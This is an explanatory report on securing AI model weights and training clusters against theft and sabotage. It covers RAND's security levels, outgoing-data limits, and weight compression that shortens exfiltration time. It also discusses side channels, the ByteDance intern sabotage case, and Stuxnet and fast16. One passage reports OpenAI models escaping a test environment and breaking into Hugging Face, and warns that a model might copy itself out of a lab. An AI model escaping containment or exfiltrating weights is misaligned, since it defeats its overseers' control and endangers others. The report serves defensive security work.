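Security staff and policymakers now discuss weight theft largely in terms that RAND introduced in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff from AI companies, and compiled 38 methods of attack that could help somebody steal weights. They sorted these into nine classes:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
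- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system, for example by finding a less protected copy
- methods specific to AI, including model extraction and distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps and side channels
- physical access, from a planted device to a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a spy as a job candidate

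RAND stresses that these are often independent routes to the same files. Spending heavily on secure software does not protect a company against bribery. The list covers only theft, so it excludes data poisoning.

The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five ranks of attacker, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). Each rank has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which describes a system that could probably stop attackers of that rank. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

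| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Access controls, logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded sites, outside reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
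| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Leading institutions can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Eight of the 38 methods were not feasible for the three lower ranks but were feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only defended against criminals may have no protection against those eight.

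The feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation using a given method succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 security. This differs from the chance that somebody will steal weights from a leading laboratory, which may have much better security but may also face many attempts.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developing the missing measures might take five years.

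### What Anthropic claims and who can check it

Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures meant to strongly protect the company's model weights against most theft attempts. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved software on staff computers.

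Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. It is the company's own standard and also covers misuse by customers. Its security controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. These attackers resemble RAND's OC3, but OC3 also includes insiders, and Anthropic said it still had to improve protection against more sophisticated insiders. The claim could therefore be true even if a capable state were able to steal the model. It also describes the company's position in May 2025, and its models and data centres have changed since then.

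Outsiders have little basis for confirming such claims. Anthropic's report lists audits among its security measures, but a company's account of its own audits is not an independent finding. RAND offers its security levels as guidance and provides no procedure for certifying that a company meets them.

The lack of an agreed test was still a concern in 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked possible projects. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance, and specifications for realistic test attacks came second in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits and tests. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

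IAPS concludes that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced threats from states. Thiergart and colleagues are writing a standard for SL5 with help from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and hope to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Taking part doesn't mean that either company has reached a lower security level.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most secrets, and nobody can memorise a terabyte the way an engineer can remember an idea from a meeting. Developers can therefore make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

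A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. On a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 GB a day, the same file takes 100 days to transfer. Defenders have that long to notice the intruder, and the developer may have replaced the model before the transfer finishes.

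#### Compression

The calculation assumes that the thief doesn't compress the file. Brown and colleagues tested how far it could be compressed. Companies already compress models, but they need the compressed model to run well immediately. A thief can compress it further and repair the damage later with some extra training.

The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a roughly 14-fold reduction, though they call it 16-fold. They then repaired the model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.014% of the original training data. The repaired model scored only 1.6% lower than the original on a broad test of knowledge. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the original model's ability must have survived in the compressed file.

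They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. The evidence for this is much weaker, because they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not show that the model still worked. Their test on a 7-billion-parameter model was also less favorable to a thief. At 1.52 bits per parameter, it scored 48.5% on the knowledge test, whereas its developers had reported about 70% for the intact model. The training used to repair the compressed model covered only 50 million tokens, so longer training might have recovered more of the lost performance.

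Brown and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful theft by assuming a fixed probability p that the defenders detect the intruder on any day. The chance of remaining undetected for T days is then:

(1 − p)^T

The table applies this to the imaginary trillion-parameter model, with a 2% chance of detection each day and a limit of 10 GB a day.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Transfer time | Chance of no detection |
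|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 13% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 14.4 days | 75% |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 1.25 days | 98% |

Compression removes much of the protection, but the developer can lower the limit. At 1.4 GB a day, the 144 GB file would again take more than 100 days.

#### Legitimate traffic

The limit on outgoing data must be high enough to serve the developer's own users. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 10 GB a day would serve about 330,000 such users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 TB of text a day, three times the size of the weights, and pictures or speech would add much more.

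Thiergart and colleagues recognise this problem. Their standard requires hardware limits on outgoing data, but assumes that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls. The arithmetic may also explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would do little harm to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The first view fits a research cluster with a few thousand users, and the second fits a public chatbot.

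Developers can reduce legitimate outgoing traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, or combining results before sending them out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* relies on the fact that ordinary text usually compresses better than weights. It proposes that the most capable model only answer questions from a weaker one, in a strictly limited number of bits. The weaker model would write the full reply for the user, so a thief would have very little capacity to send weights through the channel between the two models.

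Checking the content of outgoing data can supplement a limit on its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies ways to check a model server's replies for hidden data. It also recommends that servers send messages only in response to incoming requests and that developers know who their customers are. An intruder inside the server would then need outside help to start a transfer.

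#### Other ways out

Network limits don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. They also have to cover every connection. IAPS points out that data centres have separate networks for managing equipment, which could also carry files. A limit at one site doesn't protect a copy of the weights at another, so RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

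Anthropic's May 2025 security controls included what the company called preliminary limits on outgoing data. These limits work partly by detecting unusually heavy traffic, so that the security system can block the transfer. Anthropic hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had taken over much of the company's network would struggle to copy out the weights before being caught.

A watermark, a faint pattern that the developer adds to the weights without noticeably changing the model, can help identify a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues found it the most attractive of the three defences they examined because it was cheap and reasonably hard to remove. An owner can use it to show where a model came from, but must first get hold of the suspect weights, and the watermark doesn't identify who took them.

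### Side channels and hardware tampering

A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation, such as the electricity a chip uses or the radio waves it gives off. An attacker who measures these signals may be able to infer a secret inside the machine without logging in.

A side channel that carries one bit per second would take about 250,000 years to leak a 1 TB weight file, but a little over four minutes to leak the file's encryption key, which is often 256 bits long. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted file to read the weights. The key is therefore as important to protect as the file, and limits on outgoing network traffic don't help protect the key.

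IAPS thinks that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that independent researchers struggle to check this because manufacturers keep their designs secret. This assessment draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts, so it is better evidence that the weakness is neglected than of how often anyone exploits it. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible such attacks were. Defences include shielded rooms and racks, added electrical noise, and making a model take the same time to produce every answer so that the timing reveals nothing.

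Hardware tampering happens before the equipment reaches the data centre. Someone at a factory, warehouse or shipping company could alter a chip, and IAPS notes that cables, cooling equipment and power systems are also possible targets. The alteration might give an attacker hidden access or let them disable the equipment later. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky for Western operators, but accepts that products from elsewhere can also be compromised. It recommends that governments find out which parts come from China and move production of the important ones elsewhere.

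Accelerators are the hardest components to secure. According to Thiergart and colleagues, an attacker who can change a chip during manufacture may be able to bypass all the other protections. They recommend inspecting critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before use and periodically afterwards. For encrypted links between sites, they require two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Using different manufacturers is harder with accelerators, because few companies make the most advanced ones.

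Confidential computing offers partial protection. The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the way to the chip, which decrypts them only inside a protected area that other software can't read. In 2024, RAND's experts strongly agreed that it would be a major improvement, though not yet ready for everyday use. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues' participants ranked it fourth in importance and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using weights eighth.

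Existing products still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Vera Rubin. These chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, so they aren't fully protected if an attacker controls that processor. Manufacturers also generally don't design against physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a chip, so developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

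### The cost to research speed

Strict security slows research because it restricts how people work. Thiergart and colleagues would confine the weights to isolated enclaves, groups of machines within a single building. Every program would need to be tested and digitally signed before it could run there. The standard also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones in protected areas. Staff would have to hold new data from outside until both software and people had checked it for poisoning. Researchers who are used to trying an idea within minutes might have to wait much longer.

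The limits on outgoing data would also make it harder to train a model across several sites. Training machines exchange large amounts of data throughout a run, but enclaves in different buildings could not have a direct network connection, so anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible, and mention daily exchanges of drives only as a speculative alternative. They leave open whether strongly encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. If not, a developer would have to keep each large run in one building, which would also make the run easier to stop with a single strike.

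RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Most researchers need to run or study a model but don't need to copy its files, so a restricted interface could narrow the disagreement by letting many people work with the weights without being able to take them.

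A rough calculation shows how much strict security must reduce the risk of theft to justify slowing research. Suppose a developer is 180 days ahead of a rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If strict security slows the developer's research by 10%, it loses about 36 days of progress a year. The security is then worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (36 ÷ 180). If the slowdown is only 2%, a reduction of about 4 points is enough. Nobody has reliable figures for either the slowdown or the chance of theft, which helps explain why informed people disagree.

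The calculation also includes only the developer's own losses. If criminals or a hostile state used the stolen model to cause harm, other people would suffer much of it. IAPS argues that companies will therefore tend to spend too little on security, and recommends government standards and research funding. A common standard would also reduce the competitive risk of taking more care, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival even if nothing is stolen.

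Companies sometimes accept slower research in exchange for tighter security after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* quotes the company as saying that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the weaknesses. That incident was not a theft of OpenAI's weights, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that a model might one day try to copy itself out of a laboratory. A hardware limit on outgoing data would restrict such a model as much as it would a human thief.

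Waiting for an incident works only for measures that a company can add quickly. Isolated buildings and more secure chips take years to prepare, so Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to start on those now and be able to switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. Even that may be late for the case they consider most important, automated researchers. They note that OpenAI expects to have these by 2028, the earliest date in their own plan for SL5.

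## The ByteDance case: sabotage of training that looked like ordinary failure

Limits on outgoing data do not stop an insider who sabotages a model without stealing it. The best-known accusation of this kind concerns Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who worked for three years as an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him. Tian now admits that he interfered with another intern's work, but he and his former colleagues disagree about almost everything else, including whether the interference lasted ten days or nearly five months.

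### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

The case became public in October 2024 through rumours on Chinese social media. ByteDance responded that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to the translation in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. The company denied that he had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

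The rumours claimed that losses ran to millions of dollars and that over 8,000 GPUs were involved. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* reports that the company called these claims "seriously exaggerated", which does not rule out a substantial loss. In November ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The sum is probably close to the most the company thought it could prove.

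In a notice to staff on 5 November, ByteDance said that Tian had been unhappy with how his team shared out resources, and that in June and July 2024 he had written and altered code to attack a research project's training. UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* also cites company insiders, who said that ByteDance had first left the matter to his university. According to them, Tian kept denying the attack, blamed other interns and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him. The company then decided to sue.

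### Tian's account and his colleagues' reply

In October 2026, when he had just raised nearly $30 million for an AI start-up, Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing capacity for other researchers, according to ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). He accepted that this was wrong but described it as a vigilante act. On a podcast a few days later, he said the episode had lasted about ten days and that he had stopped the program around five times. He dismissed talk of viruses and attacks as baseless, according to TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

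Less than 13 hours after the podcast came out, a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters appeared online, and five of Tian's former teammates vouched for it by name. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) summarises it. The statement dates the sabotage from March to July 2024. It alleges that Tian altered software underlying the whole training cluster, so that several projects kept breaking down, and that he disguised the damage as sporadic faults, so that the team took turns for months looking for the cause.

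In both versions, Tian interfered with at least one training program in a dispute over computing capacity. ByteDance's 2024 notice fits the colleagues' version better than his, because it mentions altered code and an attack on a project. However, the company dated the attack only to June and July, so the colleagues are the only source for the three earlier months. They have a grievance, since the sabotage they describe ruined their own work, but they signed their names to claims Tian could challenge in court. His account has also changed, if the insiders are right that he blamed other interns in 2024.

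### What the court decided

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to a ruling Bloomberg reviewed. Huxiu calls it a first-instance judgment, and it is unclear whether it is final.

Apart from the wages, the court awarded ByteDance a sixteenth of what it asked for. The court may have found that the damage was small, that the company had failed to prove its losses, or that the contract limited what it could recover. Either stopping a colleague's program or tampering for five months could breach an internship agreement, so the award establishes that Tian broke his contract but doesn't show which account of the sabotage is correct.

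### How often large clusters fail

If the colleagues are right, engineers who worked with the cluster every day did not recognise the sabotage for months. This is plausible because they would have expected frequent breakdowns. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in AI training, reports that ByteDance sees at least one failure a day in its clusters.

The usual reference point is Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days across 16,384 GPUs, or about eight a day. Hardware caused 78% of them. The cluster still did useful work more than 90% of the time because Meta's software restarted the run automatically.

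Newer clusters are larger but seem to be more reliable per machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, a common arrangement, the whole cluster had about nine interruptions a day. On the same assumption, the Llama 3 cluster had 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. If both teams counted interruptions the same way, the rate per server fell by about 40% while cluster size doubled.

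A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day at the newer rate, or one every 50 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes, which is close to what the Llama 3 rate would produce. Its own data come from a cluster of 504 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days.

Very reliable parts still fail often in such numbers. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, gives the example of a network link that works for five years on average before it fails. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so among 100,000 links the first failure would come after roughly 26 minutes:

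43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours

Most of these failures are obvious because the run stops, and engineers can often identify the faulty part from an error code that the GPU's driver records. Gray failures are harder to notice. *MCCL* uses the term for cases where a component keeps working but more slowly than it should, such as when an overheated chip throttles itself. One slow part can hold back the whole run, sometimes for weeks without triggering an alarm.

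*The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance had 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones over three months. Engineers had to infer the implicit failures, about one in seven of the total, from their effects. The paper links these counts to a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, but a failure every three minutes would be hard to reconcile with the 97% effective training time it gives for that cluster. The counts probably cover many more machines.

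### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong results without raising an error. A chip with a tiny defect might multiply most numbers correctly but get certain combinations wrong. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), training can activate defects that the manufacturer's tests missed, because it pushes the hardware to its limits.

In a typical training run, groups of accelerators process different examples and then average their proposed adjustments to the weights, so a wrong number from one defective chip changes every copy of the model. Later training may correct a small error, but a larger one can make the model suddenly worse at predicting its training data, or produce an invalid value (NaN, or "not a number") that spreads through later calculations.

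ByteDance's monitoring system checks for a fivefold jump in the model's error or in the size of the adjustments. By the time it detects a jump, the corruption has already affected the training.

Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, about one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* also cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. In the 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, about 5% of the total. Engineers took several hours to several days to find each cause.

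UDN, citing the technology site IT Home, says ByteDance's engineers also saw erratic results in 2024, with the quality of the trained model rising and falling for reasons they couldn't work out. A defective chip or an honest programming mistake could produce the same pattern. The engineers on the 32,000-GPU job eventually traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. Sabotage would be harder to trace this way, because a hardware defect stays in one machine, whereas harmful code can cause failures on any machine that runs it.

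### The investigator's calculation

Suppose a cluster has 56 ordinary faults a week, or eight a day as in the Llama 3 run, and one deliberate act. An investigator has a test that examines each failure and raises an alarm if it looks like sabotage. The test catches 90% of deliberate acts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary faults. In an average week it raises 0.9 correct alarms and 56 × 0.05 = 2.8 false ones. The chance that any particular alarm is right is therefore:

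0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.8) ≈ 24%

The test is quite accurate, but ordinary faults are so common that false alarms outnumber acts of sabotage. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the newer failure rate would have about 200 faults a week, and only 8% of the alarms would be correct. If the original cluster had one deliberate act a year instead of one a week, only 0.6% of its alarms would be correct. An employer who dismissed people on this test alone would nearly always dismiss the wrong person.

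Further evidence can raise the figure. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance of sabotage divided by the chance of an ordinary fault. The investigator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is how often it appears after sabotage divided by how often after an ordinary fault. The odds start at 1 to 56. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which brings the odds to 18 to 56, a 24% chance of sabotage.

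The table adds two more pieces of evidence with invented but reasonable rates.

| Evidence | Appears after sabotage | Appears after ordinary faults | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sabotage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1.8% |
| Alarm from the test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 24% |
| Log of an unapproved code change shortly before | 80% | 10% | 8 | 72% |
| Failure recurs with the same code on other machines | 80% | 20% | 4 | 91% |

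Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Among ordinary faults, for instance, one piece must not make another more likely. Running the same test twice on the same data would add no evidence. The last two rows of the table aren't fully independent, because a researcher's honest mistake in an unapproved change would leave both signs. If half of the ordinary faults that followed such a change also recurred on other machines, the last ratio would be only 1.6 and the final figure about 80%.

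Excluding faults with a known hardware cause also helps less than it seems to, because the unexplained faults are the ones most likely to resemble sabotage. If hardware explains 78% of the 56 faults, about 12 remain. If the test still flagged 5% of those, an alarm among them would be right 59% of the time. But if all 2.8 false alarms come from those 12, the figure stays at 24%.

Even strong evidence that a person caused a failure doesn't prove intent. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes another Beijing case, in which an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training material and models in September 2024. He said he had thought nobody needed the files. He had promised an outsider some of the company's computing power, and prosecutors used their online messages to argue that he deleted the files to make room for the outsider's model. A court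 sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

Investigators in both Chinese cases had a limited number of suspects, all with accounts on the system. A foreign state attacking from outside can plant false evidence, which makes the attacker much harder to identify.

### Controls on insiders

The most direct control is to restrict what each account can do. A cluster's scheduling software can allow only a job's owner or an administrator to stop it. If properly enforced, that rule would have prevented even the mild version of events that Tian describes. In the deleted-files case, the company had told staff that they would lose access to the old servers, but the engineer's password still worked weeks later. He also had enough privileges to delete another department's work, and staff took 17 hours to notice.

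In code review, a second engineer reads each change before anyone can use it. In a shared cluster, review has to cover the software that all projects share as well as each project's own code, since the colleagues allege that Tian altered the shared software. A reviewer may miss a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake. Operators can make review harder to bypass by checking before each job starts that the hash of the installed software matches that of the approved version.

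Access logs record who signed in, what they changed and which jobs they stopped. They are useful as evidence only if the people they describe can't edit them, so the cluster should send each entry immediately to a separate system with different administrators. Each person also needs their own account, because a log doesn't show who used a shared password. If Tian did blame other interns, reliable logs could have cleared them quickly.

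#### Repeatable computation and comparison runs

Engineers can test a suspicious result by going back to a checkpoint and repeating the same steps. This works best if the computation is deterministic, meaning the same code and data always give exactly the same answer. Large training runs often aren't deterministic, partly because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. A computer that keeps three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round up to 101. Thousands of chips don't always finish in the same order, so two runs can differ slightly even if nobody has tampered with them.

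To make a run repeatable, engineers have to fix the order of such operations and give each step the same data every time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* includes the data requirement in its description of deterministic training. Any difference between two runs is then a sign that something has gone wrong.

Engineers can narrow down the cause by first repeating the failed steps with the same code on different machines. If the problem disappears, the original hardware is probably at fault. If it remains, they repeat the steps with an approved copy of the code. If that removes the problem, the installed code caused it, and the logs may show who changed it and when. Otherwise, the problem may lie in the data, the checkpoint or the approved code itself.

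Engineers can also make routine comparisons before anyone suspects a problem. If a fraction f of the steps contain a detectable error and the engineers recheck n steps at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 100 of a run's 100,000 steps contained errors, rechecking 1,000 steps would find at least one error about 63% of the time, and rechecking 3,000 would do so about 95% of the time. These checks would add about 1% and 3% to the run's computation. They would not detect sabotage that stops or slows a run but leaves its results correct.

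### When the controls are worth the delay

The objection to these controls, as to strict protection of model weights, is that they slow research. A researcher may change code dozens of times a day, mostly for experiments that fail within an hour, so waiting for a colleague to approve each change would be very disruptive. Fixing the order of operations can also make the chips slower, and comparison runs use computing capacity that researchers already compete for. That competition seems to have caused the dispute at ByteDance.

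Applying the strict rules only to what people share would avoid much of this burden. Researchers could change their own experiments freely, as long as these run in isolation from other people's jobs and the shared software. Changes to the shared software are less frequent and can break everybody's work, so many teams would want a second person to check them even if they trusted all their colleagues.

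By a rough calculation, review would save more time than it takes if it reliably prevented a case of sabotage that would otherwise occur more than once every three years. Suppose review takes each of ten researchers 15 minutes per working day. Over 230 days, that adds up to 575 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's time. If an undetected saboteur made five people spend half their time looking for faults for four months, the loss would be about 43 weeks, or about three times as much. Most teams probably face a lower risk than one such case every three years, so the threat of sabotage alone may not justify the delay.

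The controls are easier to justify because they also help with ordinary faults, which happen every day. The engineers on the 32,000-GPU job spent up to several days on each numerical problem and needed repeatable computation to find defective chips. A team that finds full repeatability too slow can accept small differences between runs and investigate only large ones. This would catch an error that ruins a model quickly, but could miss one that makes it slightly worse over several months.

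## Stuxnet and Olympic Destroyer: hidden causes and false evidence

The saboteur at ByteDance was an insider, but a saboteur may also be a foreign state. Investigators then have to show that an attack took place and work out who carried it out, and the attacker can obstruct either task. Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, hid the cause of the failures by showing operators normal readings while the machines broke. Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, visibly disabled computers but hid its author with planted evidence that pointed to the wrong country.

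### Stuxnet

Iran's plant at Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. The system that controlled their valves and motors had no internet connection. A Dutch mole installed Stuxnet there in autumn 2007, according to the journalist Kim Zetter in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

The version from that period closed valves so that gas built up inside the equipment. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by the American security company Symantec, found that operators saw normal values while this happened and could not change the valve settings. Later versions changed the speed of the rotors instead, and again operators received no warning.

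Staff could still see that centrifuges were breaking, but centrifuges had broken before. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put the failure rate of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges at up to 10% a year. Staff could therefore always suspect a mechanical fault, as operators can when a large AI cluster fails.

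#### How outsiders found it

Stuxnet stayed hidden for almost three years, apparently even from the engineers at the Natanz plant. It was discovered in June 2010, after copies had spread to computers outside the plant and made some of them crash. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) came from an investigation that began on 13 July. On 16 September, about three months after the discovery, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, publicly named Iran's nuclear programme as the target.

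Stuxnet's code identified Natanz as the target. It looked for centrifuges in groups of 164, with up to 18 groups in each section of the plant, which matched the published layout of Natanz. It also contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz. A government official had given Albright's institute the same figure for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008, before Stuxnet became public.

Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment Stuxnet looked for, because Iran had never told the IAEA what it had installed. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew about equipment there that IAEA inspectors did not know about, which suggests an intelligence service helped.

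Experts disagreed for longer about the valve attack. Symantec at first thought Stuxnet's authors had deliberately disabled it, because the versions then known lacked part of the code. Langner (2011) found this implausible and suggested that the missing part might belong to the plant's own software. Symantec later obtained an older version that contained the complete attack, including code to create the missing part. Langner was therefore right that the attack was meant to work, although the later versions were incomplete.

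McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues find in their technical paper *Stuxnet 0.5* that the older version was in use by November 2007 and in development by November 2005. Langner compares the two attacks in *To kill a centrifuge*, which sums up three years of work. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, notes that the earlier attack was roughly ten times as complex and stealthy as the later one, which investigators discovered fairly quickly. The way the versions spread may explain that quick discovery better than their complexity does, because the older version spread much less aggressively and fewer outsiders had a chance to find a copy.

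#### How much damage it did

The IAEA's reports show that Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 centrifuge groups in one section between November 2009 and early 2010. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. At a failure rate of 10% a year, the 8,692 centrifuges then installed would lose about 220 in three months, so ordinary breakage is a poor explanation for the replacements.

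A faulty batch of parts could explain the failures, since machines with the same defect may fail together. Albright and colleagues considered this possible, but it didn't explain why the section had run for so long before failing. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left the question open. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

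Iran's President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Symantec could not establish whether the older valve attack ever succeeded.

Stuxnet also did harm after its discovery. Zetter writes that Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. An AI developer that had confirmed one case of sabotage could face the same problem, and might search for a culprit after every unexplained fault.

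### fast16

A program called fast16 is a closer parallel to sabotage of AI training, because it corrupted calculations without damaging any machines. News reports in 2026 described it as older than Stuxnet. Two security companies that examined the code confirm the sabotage, but the reported age gap is misleading.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis of the program, found that it introduced systematic errors into the results of high-precision engineering software. It also spread to other computers on the same network so that they would all produce the same wrong results. SentinelOne named three software packages as possible targets but could not establish what the sabotage was for.

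Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions, and identified another, AUTODYN. Symantec found that the fast16 malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and concluded that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. It made the pressure in the simulated uranium look lower than it was, so engineers would have thought a working design had failed.

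Nobody knows how the engineers reacted. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies between the altered values and the rest of the results. Symantec found support for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and support for at least one older version seems to have been added after support for a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, and the attackers may then have added support for it. David Albright told Zetter that the likely effect was wasted time and lower morale. He doubts that the false results were ever used in real equipment.

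The Chinese security company Antiy argues in its response, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, that fast16 made errors that were too small to notice in a single calculation but could eventually cause bridges or dams to fail. The argument relies on SentinelOne's list of possible targets, which included software for buildings and water systems. Symantec's findings don't support it, because some of the changes were large and the program acted only in simulations of explosives.

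#### Its age and author

SentinelOne writes that fast16 is at least five years older than Stuxnet, but this compares the date of fast16's code with the date of Stuxnet's discovery. The main parts of fast16 date from July and August 2005, and Stuxnet was in development by that November, so the known difference in age is a few months. Symantec counts from fast16's code to Stuxnet's first activity and gives a gap of about two years. Antiy also rejects the five-year figure, and Zetter calls the two programs contemporaries. Nobody knows when fast16 first infected a target, so it is uncertain even which program the attackers used first.

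It took more than 20 years for fast16 to become public knowledge. In 2017 its name appeared in leaked files of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. A SentinelOne researcher found the copy in 2019, and the company published its analysis in April 2026.

The leaked files include an instruction for NSA operators to leave fast16 alone if they came across it, which suggests that it belonged to the United States or an ally. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) calls it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin", so he is more confident that a state was involved than about which one. He is less careful about the target, stating without qualification that the attackers used it against Iran. Albright thinks Iran is the most likely target but does not rule out North Korea or Syria.

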